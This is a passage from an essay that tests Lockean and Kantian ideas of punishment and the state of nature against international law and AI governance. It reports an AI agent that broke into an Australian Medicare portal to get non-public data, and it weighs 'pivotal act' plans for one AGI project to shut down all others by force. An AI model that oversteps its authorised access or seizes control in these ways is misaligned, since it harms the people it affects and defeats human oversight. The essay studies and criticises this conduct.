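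Bertoldi (2023), in *Property and international relations*, defends a different reading of Locke. She finds in him a firm rule against conquest and a condemnation of tyranny everywhere, and argues that his idea of property allows for many kinds of economy and government. Locke's chapter on conquest supports this reading, since he argues there that even a just victor may not keep the losers' land. So does §9, where he mentions the Indian in order to deny that European lawmakers have any authority over Indians.

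But Tully's charge is more about settlement than conquest, and Bertoldi's rule gives less protection against settlement. Locke says in §184 that where there is more land than the inhabitants possess and use, anyone may make use of the waste. A settler could take a valley under Locke's rule without thinking of himself as a conqueror. Nothing in Locke stops the hunters from judging that the settler is the thief and punishing him, so his theory does not favour Europeans in principle. In practice the side with more guns could act on its judgment, and no court existed to correct it.

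### Kant on war and punishment

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant called Grotius, Pufendorf and Vattel "sorry comforters". Tuck quotes Kant's complaint that people still dutifully cite the three writers to justify military aggression, although their works can have no legal force because states are under no common external constraint.

Kant argues in §57 of the *Doctrine of Right* that no war between independent states can be punitive, because only a superior can punish and no state is another's superior. He still lets a state that believes itself wronged use force where no court exists (§56), but because this force is not punishment, he limits what the winner may do. In §58 he says that the victor may not charge the loser for the costs of the war, because that would treat the loser as a convicted wrongdoer. Locke lets a just victor collect those costs. Kant's rule is harsh on a country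 that has repelled an unprovoked invasion, but it also forbids a successful invader to make its victims pay for the war.

Kant let Ruth force Hugh into a common government, but he denied that states may force one another into one. States already have a lawful constitution within their borders, he argued, so others no longer have the right to compel them. He proposed instead a voluntary league that its members may leave. The difference between the two cases is serious, because a people that an outside power forces under its rule may lose the only courts it has, while Hugh has none to lose. Kant's position has a drawback, which he accepted in §61: what states hold remains provisional, as Ruth's canoe does, until they form a wider union.

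He was also clearer than Locke about settlers. Under §62 they may not take land that herding or hunting peoples depend on, except by a contract that does not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance. He rejected the excuse that force would bring civilisation. The settlers presumably cannot claim, as Ruth can, that they are unable to avoid their neighbours, because they could have stayed at home.

Most recent just war theorists also reject punishment as a reason for war, partly because victims cannot judge their attackers impartially. Koons (2026) disagrees, arguing in *The Justice of Punitive Wars* that an international treaty organisation may wage war on one of its members to punish it for wronging another state. The war would force the offender to accept punitive terms afterwards, such as reparations or a new constitution, and those terms, rather than the war itself, would be the punishment.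 The organisation would need enough resources to fight, a reason to care about the offence, and enough impartiality that no single member could decide the case.

This handles the problem of partiality better than Grotius did. But no existing body clearly meets the conditions, because an organisation strong enough to fight a major power usually depends on another major power. Koons also has to explain why ordinary citizens should bear a penalty for what their state did. He compares the state to a baseball team that loses its championships for cheating, where each player loses only something he had as a member. Citizens have much more at stake. If the terms of peace empty the public treasury, hospitals close, and some of the patients will have opposed the war.

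### What the law now permits

The United Nations Charter (1945) matches Kant's view on force. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack, under Article 51, and action authorised by the Security Council. A state may no longer go to war to punish another state or to recover territory it lost long ago. The Council can authorise force against an aggressor, but any of its five permanent members can veto the decision, so in practice the Council cannot act against them.

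States still sometimes describe their use of force as law enforcement. In January 2026 American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug charges, and American officials called the raid a law enforcement operation. The UN Charter's ban on force has no exception for making an arrest, and such an exception would let any state attack another after indicting its president.

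States may put pressure on one another without force. Some pressure, such as cancelling a visit or ending voluntary aid, is lawful anyway. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation, which the law excuses because the other state broke one first. The International Law Commission, a body of experts that the UN General Assembly set up, stated the rules in its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Articles 49 to 53 set these main conditions:

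- **Purpose.** The injured state may act only to make the other state comply with its obligations, which include reparation. It may not act to punish.
- **Means.** It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, and as far as possible it must choose measures that it can later reverse.
- **Proportion.** The measure must be commensurate with the injury.
- **Warning.** It must first call on the other state to comply, and normally also announce the measure and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent steps to protect its rights in the meantime.
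- **End.** It must stop when the other state complies, and also if the breach has ended and a court with power to bind both sides has the case.

Grotius would have recognised several of these conditions. He required a state to demand redress before going to war, and noted that the Romans gave the other side about a month to respond. He also let a state hold a foreigner's goods as security, provided it returned them once the foreigner had obeyed the judgment. But states may no longer go beyond securing their rights and punish a wrongdoer.

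The International Court of Justice applied the rule on proportion in 1997. Hungary had abandoned a joint project with Czechoslovakia to dam the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the shared stretch of the river into a canal on its own territory. The court found that Hungary had broken the treaty, but also that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. Ruth and Hugh could never get this kind of correction on the island. The court could provide it because both states had agreed to let it decide.

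Only states may take countermeasures. The Declaration of Paris abolished privateering in 1856 among the states that accepted it, so a captain like van Heemskerck today could not rely even on a government commission. Article 8 makes a state responsible for what a company does on its instructions, but the law of countermeasures gives no defence to a company that acts on its own.

The Articles leave Martha's position open. Article 48 lets any state demand that another stop breaching an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, such as the prohibition of genocide. Article 54 provides only that the chapter does not affect the right of such states to take "lawful measures". The Commission chose this phrase because its members disagreed about whether uninjured states may take countermeasures, and it found too little state practice to settle the matter. The International Court of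 Justice had held in 1986 that the United States could not take countermeasures against Nicaragua for wrongs Nicaragua had done to its neighbours.

State practice has since moved toward allowing countermeasures by states that were not themselves injured. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union, the United States and other governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, although Russia had not attacked them. International law normally protects a foreign central bank's property, so the freeze is easiest to defend as a countermeasure on Ukraine's behalf. In December 2025 the EU extended its part of the freeze indefinitely, but its leaders decided to fund a €90 billion loan to Ukraine by borrowing rather than by using the Russian money. Freezing the money rather than spending it matters under the Articles on State Responsibility, because a government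 can return frozen money when Russia complies.

There is a good argument for letting uninjured states act in this way, because a state that has lost its political independence or most of its trade may be unable to put pressure on anyone, just as a murdered man cannot punish his killer. The danger is that powerful states will mostly notice the crimes of their rivals. Limiting them to peaceful and reversible measures does not remove this danger but makes their mistakes easier to undo.

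### Trying foreigners for crimes committed abroad

International law still recognizes a right to punish wrongs done to strangers, but courts exercise it. Under universal jurisdiction, a state may try someone for certain crimes even if they took place elsewhere and neither the accused nor the victims are its citizens. Piracy is the oldest example. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 oblige states to look for people suspected of the gravest war crimes and to try them or hand them over. The Convention against Torture (1984) has a similar rule.

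When a Jerusalem court tried the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in 1961, it cited Grotius on the natural right to punish. Israeli agents had abducted Eichmann from Argentina, but universal jurisdiction does not include a right to abduct suspects. A state may try a suspect whom it finds on its territory or whom another government hands over. In June 2025, for example, a court in Frankfurt sentenced a Syrian doctor to life in prison for torturing and killing detainees in Syria.

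This comes close to Locke's right of everyone to punish, but with a public trial in place of private judgment. It also deals with the weakness of his argument about foreigners, because German courts do not need to claim that the doctor tacitly accepted German law by living in Germany. The prohibition of torture already bound him in Syria.

The right is much more limited against people in power. The International Court of Justice held in 2002 that Belgium could not issue an arrest warrant for a serving Congolese foreign minister. In July 2025 France's highest court cancelled a warrant for Bashar al-Assad because he had still been Syria's president when French judges issued it, though it left them free to issue a new one now that he was out of office. These immunities let officials deal with other governments without fear of arrest, but they also protect rulers most when they are best able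 to commit the crimes.

### Müller's case for an impartial institution

International courts could avoid some of these problems, but they must justify their right to try defendants. In her 2019 article, Müller considers two justifications. The first is that crimes against humanity harm humanity as a whole, which gives humanity a victim's claim against the offender. This is close to Locke's idea of a "trespass against the whole species". The second relies on the general right to punish that she traces to Locke. She finds neither convincing as it stands, and defends a version of the second that adds a democratic condition.

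Müller develops this view in her book, arguing that everyone has human rights and a duty to enforce them for everyone else, which people normally fulfill by dividing the work among just states. When a state fails to protect its people's fundamental rights, she argues, the duty returns to everyone, along with an equal right to punish those responsible. Equals who compete to use this right face the same problem Ruth and Martha had over Hugh's sentence, so she concludes that an impartial institution should exercise it for them.

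*The Permissibility of Punishment* (2024), another chapter of the book, accepts Locke's claim that punishment protects rights by deterring crime, but uses it only to justify having the practice. Other considerations, including the moral standing of individuals and their equality, determine whom the institution may punish, so a court may not convict an innocent general to frighten other generals.

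The International Criminal Court is Müller's main example in *The Right to Punish*. In March 2023 it issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin and Russia's commissioner for children's rights over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Müller explains that neither Russia nor Ukraine was a member, but that Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory. (Ukraine joined in January 2025.) She holds that such a court can have authority over people whose states never consented to it, provided the court is as fair as possible, treats those subject to it as equals, and draws its authority from democratic procedures.

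Simple conventions could solve some of the problems of competing enforcers without an institution, but not all of them. States could agree that whoever holds the suspect tries him and that nobody tries him twice. This would prevent two sentences from adding up to thirty days when neither judge thought the man deserved more than twenty. It would not make the judges treat each other as equals, because the state that caught him would still decide the case for everyone. It also would not help when states disagree about whether there was a crime at all.

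Müller's argument explains why people who want to punish should pool their rights, but a defendant such as Putin can reply that he never consented to pool his. If Locke is right, this reply fails because anyone could already have punished him, so he loses nothing when they appoint one careful judge in place of many careless ones. A follower of Kant would deny that individuals have any such right to pool. Müller's conclusion therefore depends on the Lockean premise that everyone already has the right to punish.

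The court also falls short of Müller's own conditions. Its members elect judges and prosecutors by one vote per state, which gives a citizen of Luxembourg far more weight than a citizen of Nigeria. Citizens of non-member states such as Russia have no say, although the court may try them for crimes on a member's territory. Müller thinks an international court's authority comes from democratic procedure, so the court's authority over Russians seems incomplete.

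The International Criminal Court has no police, and by a 2015 count, 73 per cent of the world's armed forces belong to countries that are not members. Mongolia, a member, received Putin in September 2024 and did not arrest him. The Philippines handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, in March 2025, although it had left the court in 2019. Governments no longer compete to pass judgment in such cases, but each still decides whether to enforce the court's judgment.

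That is an improvement over Grotius's captain, who judged the case, carried out the sentence and shared in the proceeds, but it is uneven because a defendant's chances depend on who governs the country he is in.

Müller's argument gives less guidance about what to do before an impartial institution exists. She describes how the Allies faced this question in 1945. Stalin had earlier proposed, perhaps as a joke, to shoot fifty thousand German officers, and the British long preferred to deal with the main Nazi leaders without a full trial. The Allies instead set up a joint tribunal at Nuremberg, with judges from the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union. By acting together, the four powers avoided competing with one another and gave the defendants a hearing. But the court tried only the losers of the war, and the Soviet Union had massacred twenty-two thousand Polish officers and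 prisoners in the Katyn forest and elsewhere.

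## Whether the lack of a world authority over AI is a state of nature

The heads of several leading AI companies have said that artificial intelligence could threaten human survival, yet no single body can give orders to all of these companies. Locke's state of nature, in which anyone may enforce the moral law, is a relation between parties who have no common judge. The lack of a world authority over AI therefore doesn't by itself put all of humanity in a state of nature. To decide whether someone may enforce the moral law against a reckless developer, we have to ask whether those two parties have a common judge.

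### Two firms, then two states

Suppose the people who run firm A sincerely believe that an AI project at firm B endangers everyone, because the system may escape its operators' control. B's engineers have seen the same evidence and sincerely think the project is safe. Both firms accept the moral rule that nobody may endanger the whole world, but they disagree about the danger, as Ruth and Martha did over the wind and the fire.

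**Both firms in one country.** If both firms are in California, A can ask a court to stop B, take its evidence to the state's attorney general, or press legislators for a new law. All of these may fail. The court may find the danger too speculative, and there may be no statute against what B is doing. But the court's decision binds both firms, so they have a common judge. This is true even if A is likely to lose, because a weak government is still a government if people can take their cases to its judges. Locke allows an exception for an attack that leaves no time to reach a judge, but a project that takes months or years usually leaves time.

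If firm B is in France and firm A is in another country, A can sue B in a French court, whose judgment would bind both firms, even though no world court hears complaints by one company against another. If B also does business in the United States, American courts may have authority over it too. The firms would lack a common judge if B worked from a country whose government had collapsed or whose courts turned foreigners away.

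Even then, on Locke's account, A would have no right to punish B. A firm can only have the powers that its owners and employees gave it, and they have already handed over their power to punish to the commonwealths they belong to, like the Swiss man in Locke's example of the American woods.

Suppose instead that firm A has a grievance against B, a laboratory that a foreign government runs for its army. Courts in A's country will usually refuse to judge another state's governmental acts, though many will hear disputes about its commercial ones. The foreign state's own courts might hear A, and if they are independent enough to rule against their government, A and that government have a common judge. If the judges take orders from the rulers, A is like a subject with a grievance against Locke's absolute monarch. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states. Many investment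 treaties let a company take a government to arbitration over its treatment of the company's investments, but an arbitration tribunal could not close an army laboratory. A and the foreign state will therefore often be in a state of nature. A's remedy is to persuade its own government to act, since a private company may not take countermeasures.

If A's government takes up the complaint, whether the two states are in a state of nature depends on which states they are. Two members of the European Union have a common judge on many matters, because the EU's Court of Justice can rule against a member state and fine it for ignoring the ruling. But the EU's AI law does not cover military uses, so it would be little help against an army laboratory. The United States and China have no such court, so on AI they are in a state of nature with each other, as Locke said independent princes were. The United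 States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Each can also veto decisions of the UN Security Council.

### Whether there is a settled law

Locke thought a state of nature lacks a settled law, an impartial judge and the power to enforce judgments. Governments had begun to supply all three for AI by the end of 2026, but very unevenly.

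The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models itself and fine their providers.

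In the United States, several states have acted on AI before Congress. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, to follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.

None of these laws settles the dispute between A and B, because none sets the probability of catastrophe at which a project must stop. California mainly holds a developer to the plan it wrote. The Commission can go further and reject a provider's assessment, but it has no numerical limit to apply either. Even if A and B agreed that the chance of catastrophe was one in 10,000, they could still disagree about whether the law permits the project.

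The EU's law also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. B could keep its system for a year in its own laboratory, where A thinks it is most dangerous, and be largely outside the Act during that time.

Between states there is much less law. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay on AI and international law, cites a UN advisory body's study of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. The seven rich countries of the G7 had joined all of them, and more than a hundred countries had joined none. The essay also says that most governments outside the EU have been wary of passing laws on AI for fear of losing a competitive advantage. Locke would have recognised this as a kind of partiality. If B's own country expects jobs, taxes and weapons from B, its officials have a motive to judge the project safe.

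### Who could judge

In Europe the Commission can judge whether a provider has broken the AI Act, and the Court of Justice can review its fines. The Act gives a right of complaint to companies that build products on B's model, and lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission to a dangerous model. A has no formal right to start a case just because it is B's rival. This restriction is sensible, because A would profit if the Commission stopped B. A could still send the Commission its evidence, but officials should read its warnings with that interest in mind.

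Other recent arrangements provide no judge. The White House Accord, which leading American AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. If B signed it and then ignored it, A could accuse B of breaking its word but could not ask a court to enforce the accord. The dialogue on AI between the United States and China, which Washington announced on 25 September, gives the two governments a place to talk, which may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But if they disagree about whether a Chinese project is safe, each will still decide for itself.

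In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of forty experts to report on AI's risks and benefits, and a regular global dialogue among governments. Neither body can inspect a laboratory or give an order. Like the castaways' three elders, they lack the authority that even a government with too few constables has. Better evidence from the panel could narrow the disagreement between A and B, but it would not oblige either to give way.

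### Who could stop a project

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. That may not be enough to make a breach what Locke called an ill bargain. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking the rules would gain B 2 per cent of a year's turnover and that the Commission catches half of all breaches. The expected fine is then at most 1.5 per cent of turnover, so B can expect to profit. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the European market may worry B more. But the Commission cannot shut down B's computers in Texas, so B can keep running the model there if it has no European customers or is willing to lose them.

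The American government could close an AI company's data centre in a day with a court order, since a data centre is a large building that needs a great deal of electricity. *Silicon Sovereigns* describes economic and political power moving from governments to companies. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models of 2022, and lawyers for governments have struggled against better-resourced corporate opponents. The essay compares today's technology companies to the English East India Company, but grants that they lack the same degree of economic and military power. The East India Company had its own army, while an AI company has none to stop the police from arresting its managers.

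No power above the states can do the same to them, because governments have repeatedly declined to create one. *Silicon Sovereigns* recounts how British and American internationalists planned between 1920 and 1950 to put military aviation, and later atomic weapons, under international control. They hoped an international air force would keep the peace. By the end of 1944 support for the idea had faded, and the founders of the UN settled for a promise in Article 43 of its Charter that members would negotiate agreements "as soon as possible" to make national forces available to the Security Council. The members never concluded those agreements.

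### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how much power a national government has over a foreign developer. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing and taking its own steps on a computer.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI had told the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It found a way in on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

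OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or personal information.

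OpenAI and the Australian state had a common judge. Australia's computer-crime law covers acts abroad that have results in Australia, and OpenAI has staff in the country. The victim was a government agency, but Australia would not have been judging its own case, because its courts can rule against its government. OpenAI could have defended itself before them.

The courts could do little, however, because the government did not know about the breach until OpenAI reported it. At a parliamentary committee hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited to understand the facts first, and that it should have told those affected much sooner. The company has warned more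 than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents did things nobody had intended.

The law did not require the email either. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Parliament that notification was at their own discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. California's reporting law would probably not have helped. It treats a loss of control over a model as reportable only if someone dies or is injured, and the reports go to a Californian office, not to a foreign victim.

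Parliament also depended on the company's cooperation for its hearing, because a parliament has no practical way to compel a witness who stays abroad. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Kwon, who flew in from the United States and began with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI had good reasons to send someone, since it wants Australian customers and hopes to influence Australian law. A separate Senate inquiry had sent written requests to Altman and to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI*, 2026).

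Some experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted, according to the title of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). But the basic offence of unauthorised access in Australia's Criminal Code requires a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. OpenAI says that the breach was unintentional, and the AI agent is not a person. Locke similarly treats an offender as normally someone who has chosen to break the rule. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). When reporters asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether this was because the company had technically broken no law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

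The government had already commissioned a review. Its *Terms of Reference*, which the prime minister's department (PM&C) published on 24 September, included whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement were sufficient. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but it did not publish the review. It plans to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties and to require AI companies to report incidents quickly. It will also consider a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm, which would remove the need to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Legislation is due in 2027.

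Australia's main difficulties were that its laws did not fit the case and that it could not detect the breach itself. Its parliament can fix the laws and perhaps improve detection. A new regulator could fine OpenAI, which has a business in Australia to protect. It would have much less power over a developer with no staff, customers or property there, and would need help from that developer's own government. Australian officials could not have entered OpenAI's San Francisco offices in June to stop the test. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Albanese used the breach to argue for global safeguards, which suggests that he saw the limits of a national answer.

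The case is also an easy test of a government's reach, because Albanese called the direct harm minor and OpenAI reported itself, apologised and said it would welcome a legal duty to report. We would learn more from a company that denied everything, or from a break-in that killed people.

### A state of nature among states, but not among firms

On a strict reading of Locke, AI has changed very little. States that share no court are in a state of nature over AI, as they are over fishing grounds and rivers. Firms and individuals mostly are not, because their governments usually give them a common judge, even across borders. If the American government thinks that a foreign project endangers its people, it may demand that the project stop, and it may take whatever steps the law allows. A firm that has evidence of the danger may give it to its government.

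This reading fits Locke's definition and the facts about courts, but the people who worry most about AI will find it irrelevant. If they are right about the danger, everyone may die while a case waits for a hearing. In their view, an authority too weak to stop a catastrophe is in effect absent, whatever its legal powers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the weakness they have in mind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No police force could collect all the glass, so someone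 would eventually use such a bomb.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

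1. **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law.
2. **Limited capacity for global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need every country's cooperation, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

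The world still meets this description. The Australian government could not detect a break-in on its own website, and the United States and China have agreed to little more than talks. Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's condition gives the second reading some support against Locke. Locke advises a man who cannot get to a court to be patient, since his son may take up the case. That advice makes sense after a robbery, but not before a disaster that would leave no sons and no courts. Perhaps the test for whether a government counts as one should be stricter when the danger is greater.

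Bostrom's semi-anarchic condition differs from Locke's state of nature. Bostrom's concerns what authorities are able to prevent, while Locke's concerns whether anyone has authority over both sides. A world government with honest courts and a weak police force would still be semi-anarchic, although everyone would have a common judge. Two castaways who could see each other all day could easily police their island, but they would still be in a state of nature because no one would have authority over them both.

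Limited policing is also much too common to restore everyone's natural right. No government has ever made crime virtually impossible, so if limited policing were enough to put people in a state of nature, nobody would ever have left it. A defender of the second reading can reply that a government's weakness matters only when it makes a catastrophe likely. This is a better position, but it depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which A and B disagree about. A would have to settle that question in its own favour to show that it had no judge to take the question to. B could use the same reasoning to resist, and so could a third firm that feared A's project more than B's.

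Bostrom's worst case also differs from that of firm B. The person with the glass and the battery is one of billions and can work in a kitchen. B, as we have described it, needs expensive equipment and many employees, so its government can find it. If that government does nothing, it is more likely to doubt the danger, or to want to stay ahead of other countries, than to be unable to act. Cheaper methods could change this by letting small groups build what only large companies can build now. Limited policing would then be an obstacle, but a private firm would be no better than a government at finding every small group.

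The two readings are closest in the case of rival states, where the limited capacity for global governance is largely the same thing as the lack of a common judge. A government that fears a foreign project has no court it can rely on. Bostrom proposes building the missing capacity. In some cases he thinks this could be limited to measures such as licensing, or letting a few closely monitored suppliers provide a dangerous service. A general ability to deal with black balls would take constant surveillance of the whole world and far stronger global institutions. Locke's warning about power without law is a reason to put laws and judges above a world police force before giving it the power to watch everyone.

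## The case for an AI developer enforcing alone, and its critics

Suppose firm A has taken its evidence about firm B's project to its government, the government has done nothing, and A now proposes to stop B by itself. To justify this on Locke's principles, A would need an argument like the following:

1. No common judge has authority over both A and B.
2. B's project breaks the law of nature, because it recklessly endangers everyone's lives.
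3. A still holds the natural executive right.
4. What A plans to do stays within the limits of that right.
5. A has no overriding duty to help build a common authority, or to wait for one.

A depends on all five premises. Nobody seems to have defended the whole argument in print, but writers on AI have defended some of the premises and denied others, usually without mentioning Locke.

Those who do cite Locke have other purposes. *Locke, Meet Claude*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, applies his theory of property to AI tools, on the ground that they will increasingly be products of their users' labour. Chung and Schiff's *AI and the Social Contract* assesses the governance of AI against five theories of the social contract, including Locke's and Nozick's. Its questions, whether that governance is legitimate and whether people have consented to it, concern public power rather than private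 enforcement.

### Whether the rival has a judge and the developer has a right

Whether an AI developer and its rival have a common judge depends on who the rival is, but writers on AI tend to describe the whole industry at once, which hides the difference between a private company and a foreign army's laboratory. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), for example, describes a race between developers who wish, or claim to wish, to slow down but cannot, because the others would overtake them. Two firms in California could be in this position, but they would still have a common judge, because the state could pass a law slowing them both even if it had not done so.

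Writers on AI have rarely discussed whether a company can hold a right to enforce morality. Locke's theory does not support an AI developer's claim to such a right, because the developer's owners and staff have already given their power to punish to their commonwealths.

Grotius is more useful to A because he claimed the right for his client, a trading company. But A would then have the same weakness as a judge that the company had. A would stand to gain from its own verdict, because some of B's customers will come to A if B closes.

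### Whether imposing a risk is an offence

B's engineers believe that their project is safe, whereas Locke's offenders have normally chosen to do wrong. A therefore has to show that exposing people to a risk can itself wrong them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that it can. He was addressing libertarians, who might think that any limit on AI developers violates the developers' freedom.

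Soares began with a factory owner whose lead dust threatens the child next door. A libertarian can say that the owner should pay for the damage, and that he should carry liability insurance if he might cause more damage than he could pay for. Without insurance, he keeps the profits when things go well and his neighbours bear the loss when they don't, which Soares called a form of theft.

Ordinary insurance does not work for human extinction. An insurer would sell the policy for almost nothing, because nobody would be left to claim on it. Soares concluded that the developer must pay everyone whose life it puts at risk, in advance and in proportion to the danger. He called this "apocalypse insurance".

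One reader tried to work out the premium from an estimate by superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, that AI had a 0.38 per cent chance of causing an apocalypse before 2100. The reader valued the world at twenty years of its economic output and spread the expected loss over 77 annual payments. This gave about $100 billion a year, or roughly $12 for each person alive, though the calculation puts no value on their lives.

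The result depends heavily on the probability. At 10 per cent, the same method gives about $2.6 trillion a year, which no company could pay. At one in a million, it gives about $26 million, which a large developer would hardly notice. A and B disagree about this probability, so the scheme needs someone to set it for both of them. Soares suggested large prediction markets, but people who bet on extinction could not collect if they won, which is also the defect of the insurance policy.

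Other readers raised objections of principle. One observed that some people would refuse any sum, so a single person could make a project uninsurable and the scheme would amount to a ban. Another pointed out that Rothbard, Nozick's critic, allowed force only against a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct". By that standard, B commits no aggression until it is too late to stop it. The reader thought this counted against Rothbard's standard, and that seems right, since the standard would allow force to prevent a punch but not to prevent extinction, which is far worse.

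Even if Soares is right that B owes everyone a payment, A may not collect it. In Locke's scheme only the person wronged may claim reparation, so each of A's staff could claim only their own $12. If A is building a similar system, it would owe premiums too. Soares did not want companies to enforce the debt. He would have preferred firms to refuse to trade with anyone uninsured, but he doubted humanity could organise this, so he called for a worldwide halt that states would enforce.

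A longer reply to his post came much closer to A's argument by extending self-defence one step at a time. You may grab a man's arm before his punch lands. If you learn that your neighbour plans to poison you, you may act before he does it. If he stacks dynamite against your wall and insists that it is only for show, you may stop him before he lights the fuse. If he builds a nuclear reactor at home out of scientific curiosity, and is far more confident in his skill than you are, the reader thought you might use force here too, provided a reasonable person would judge that he was very likely to do you serious harm. The same could then apply to someone who builds a very powerful AI without enough precautions.

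This is a plausible extension of Locke, who lets people act before a blow falls, and it avoids Soares's difficulty about price. But it depends on what a reasonable person would believe, and A and B each think they are being reasonable. The reader saw this and imagined a body of strict inspectors whose approval everyone could check. An outsider who knew that the inspectors had passed the reactor would have no excuse for attacking it. The argument for private self-defence therefore needs something close to a regulator.

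The reader also advised against force in practice. A small group that damaged an AI laboratory would go to prison, discredit everyone who shared its fears and delay the laboratory only slightly, while other laboratories became more secretive. The reader concluded that the only real course for now was to persuade people.

### One project to halt all the others

Some people who feared AI in the early 2020s had something larger in mind than stopping one rival. They spoke of a "pivotal act", a term defined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* explains that the term originally referred to actions that would still make a large positive difference a billion years later. The author first heard it discussed in 2020, and it spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. Many people picked it up from context and used it more loosely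 than Yudkowsky had defined it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Under one proposal, the first project to build AGI safely would use it to shut down every other AGI project in the world, by force if necessary, so that no later project could build a dangerous one.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised this idea in 2022. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably do so eventually, but he denied that the first successful project should therefore stop the rest. His main objection was to the harm the plan would do in the years before anyone carried it out. A team that meant to overpower everyone else would have trouble cooperating with other institutions, and its members would distrust one another as it grew. Once it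 had the power to act, it would feel pressure to do so before anyone could stop it. Staff would leave and talk about the plan, and rival developers who feared an attack would race harder and take more risks.

Critch also thought the plan unnecessary, because a developer with alarming AI capabilities could demonstrate them to influential outsiders with no stake in the race, who could then help regulate everyone. He accepted that humanity might need some means of shutting down an AI that had escaped control, or a project run by an irresponsible nation. But he thought it mattered a great deal who held that power, and that AI developers should not be the ones planning to use it. He repeated the distinction in a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, arguing that humanity should make a large change of course but that nobody should try to get the whole change from a single person or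 institution.

A critic replied that demonstrations often fail to move governments. The world has not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, the critic argued, even though everyone understands what a plague is and no vast industry backs the experiments. The critic thought a single project was far more likely to succeed than an agreement among all the major governments, even allowing for the problems Critch described. Critch answered that the critic was still judging the act by itself and ignoring the effects of intending it beforehand.

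The critic is right that governments often ignore warnings. But another reader asked what the successful project would do the next day. Every government would regard the project as an enemy and start rebuilding what it had lost. To keep other projects closed, the successful project would have to be able to defeat the world's armies, and then either govern or control whoever governed.

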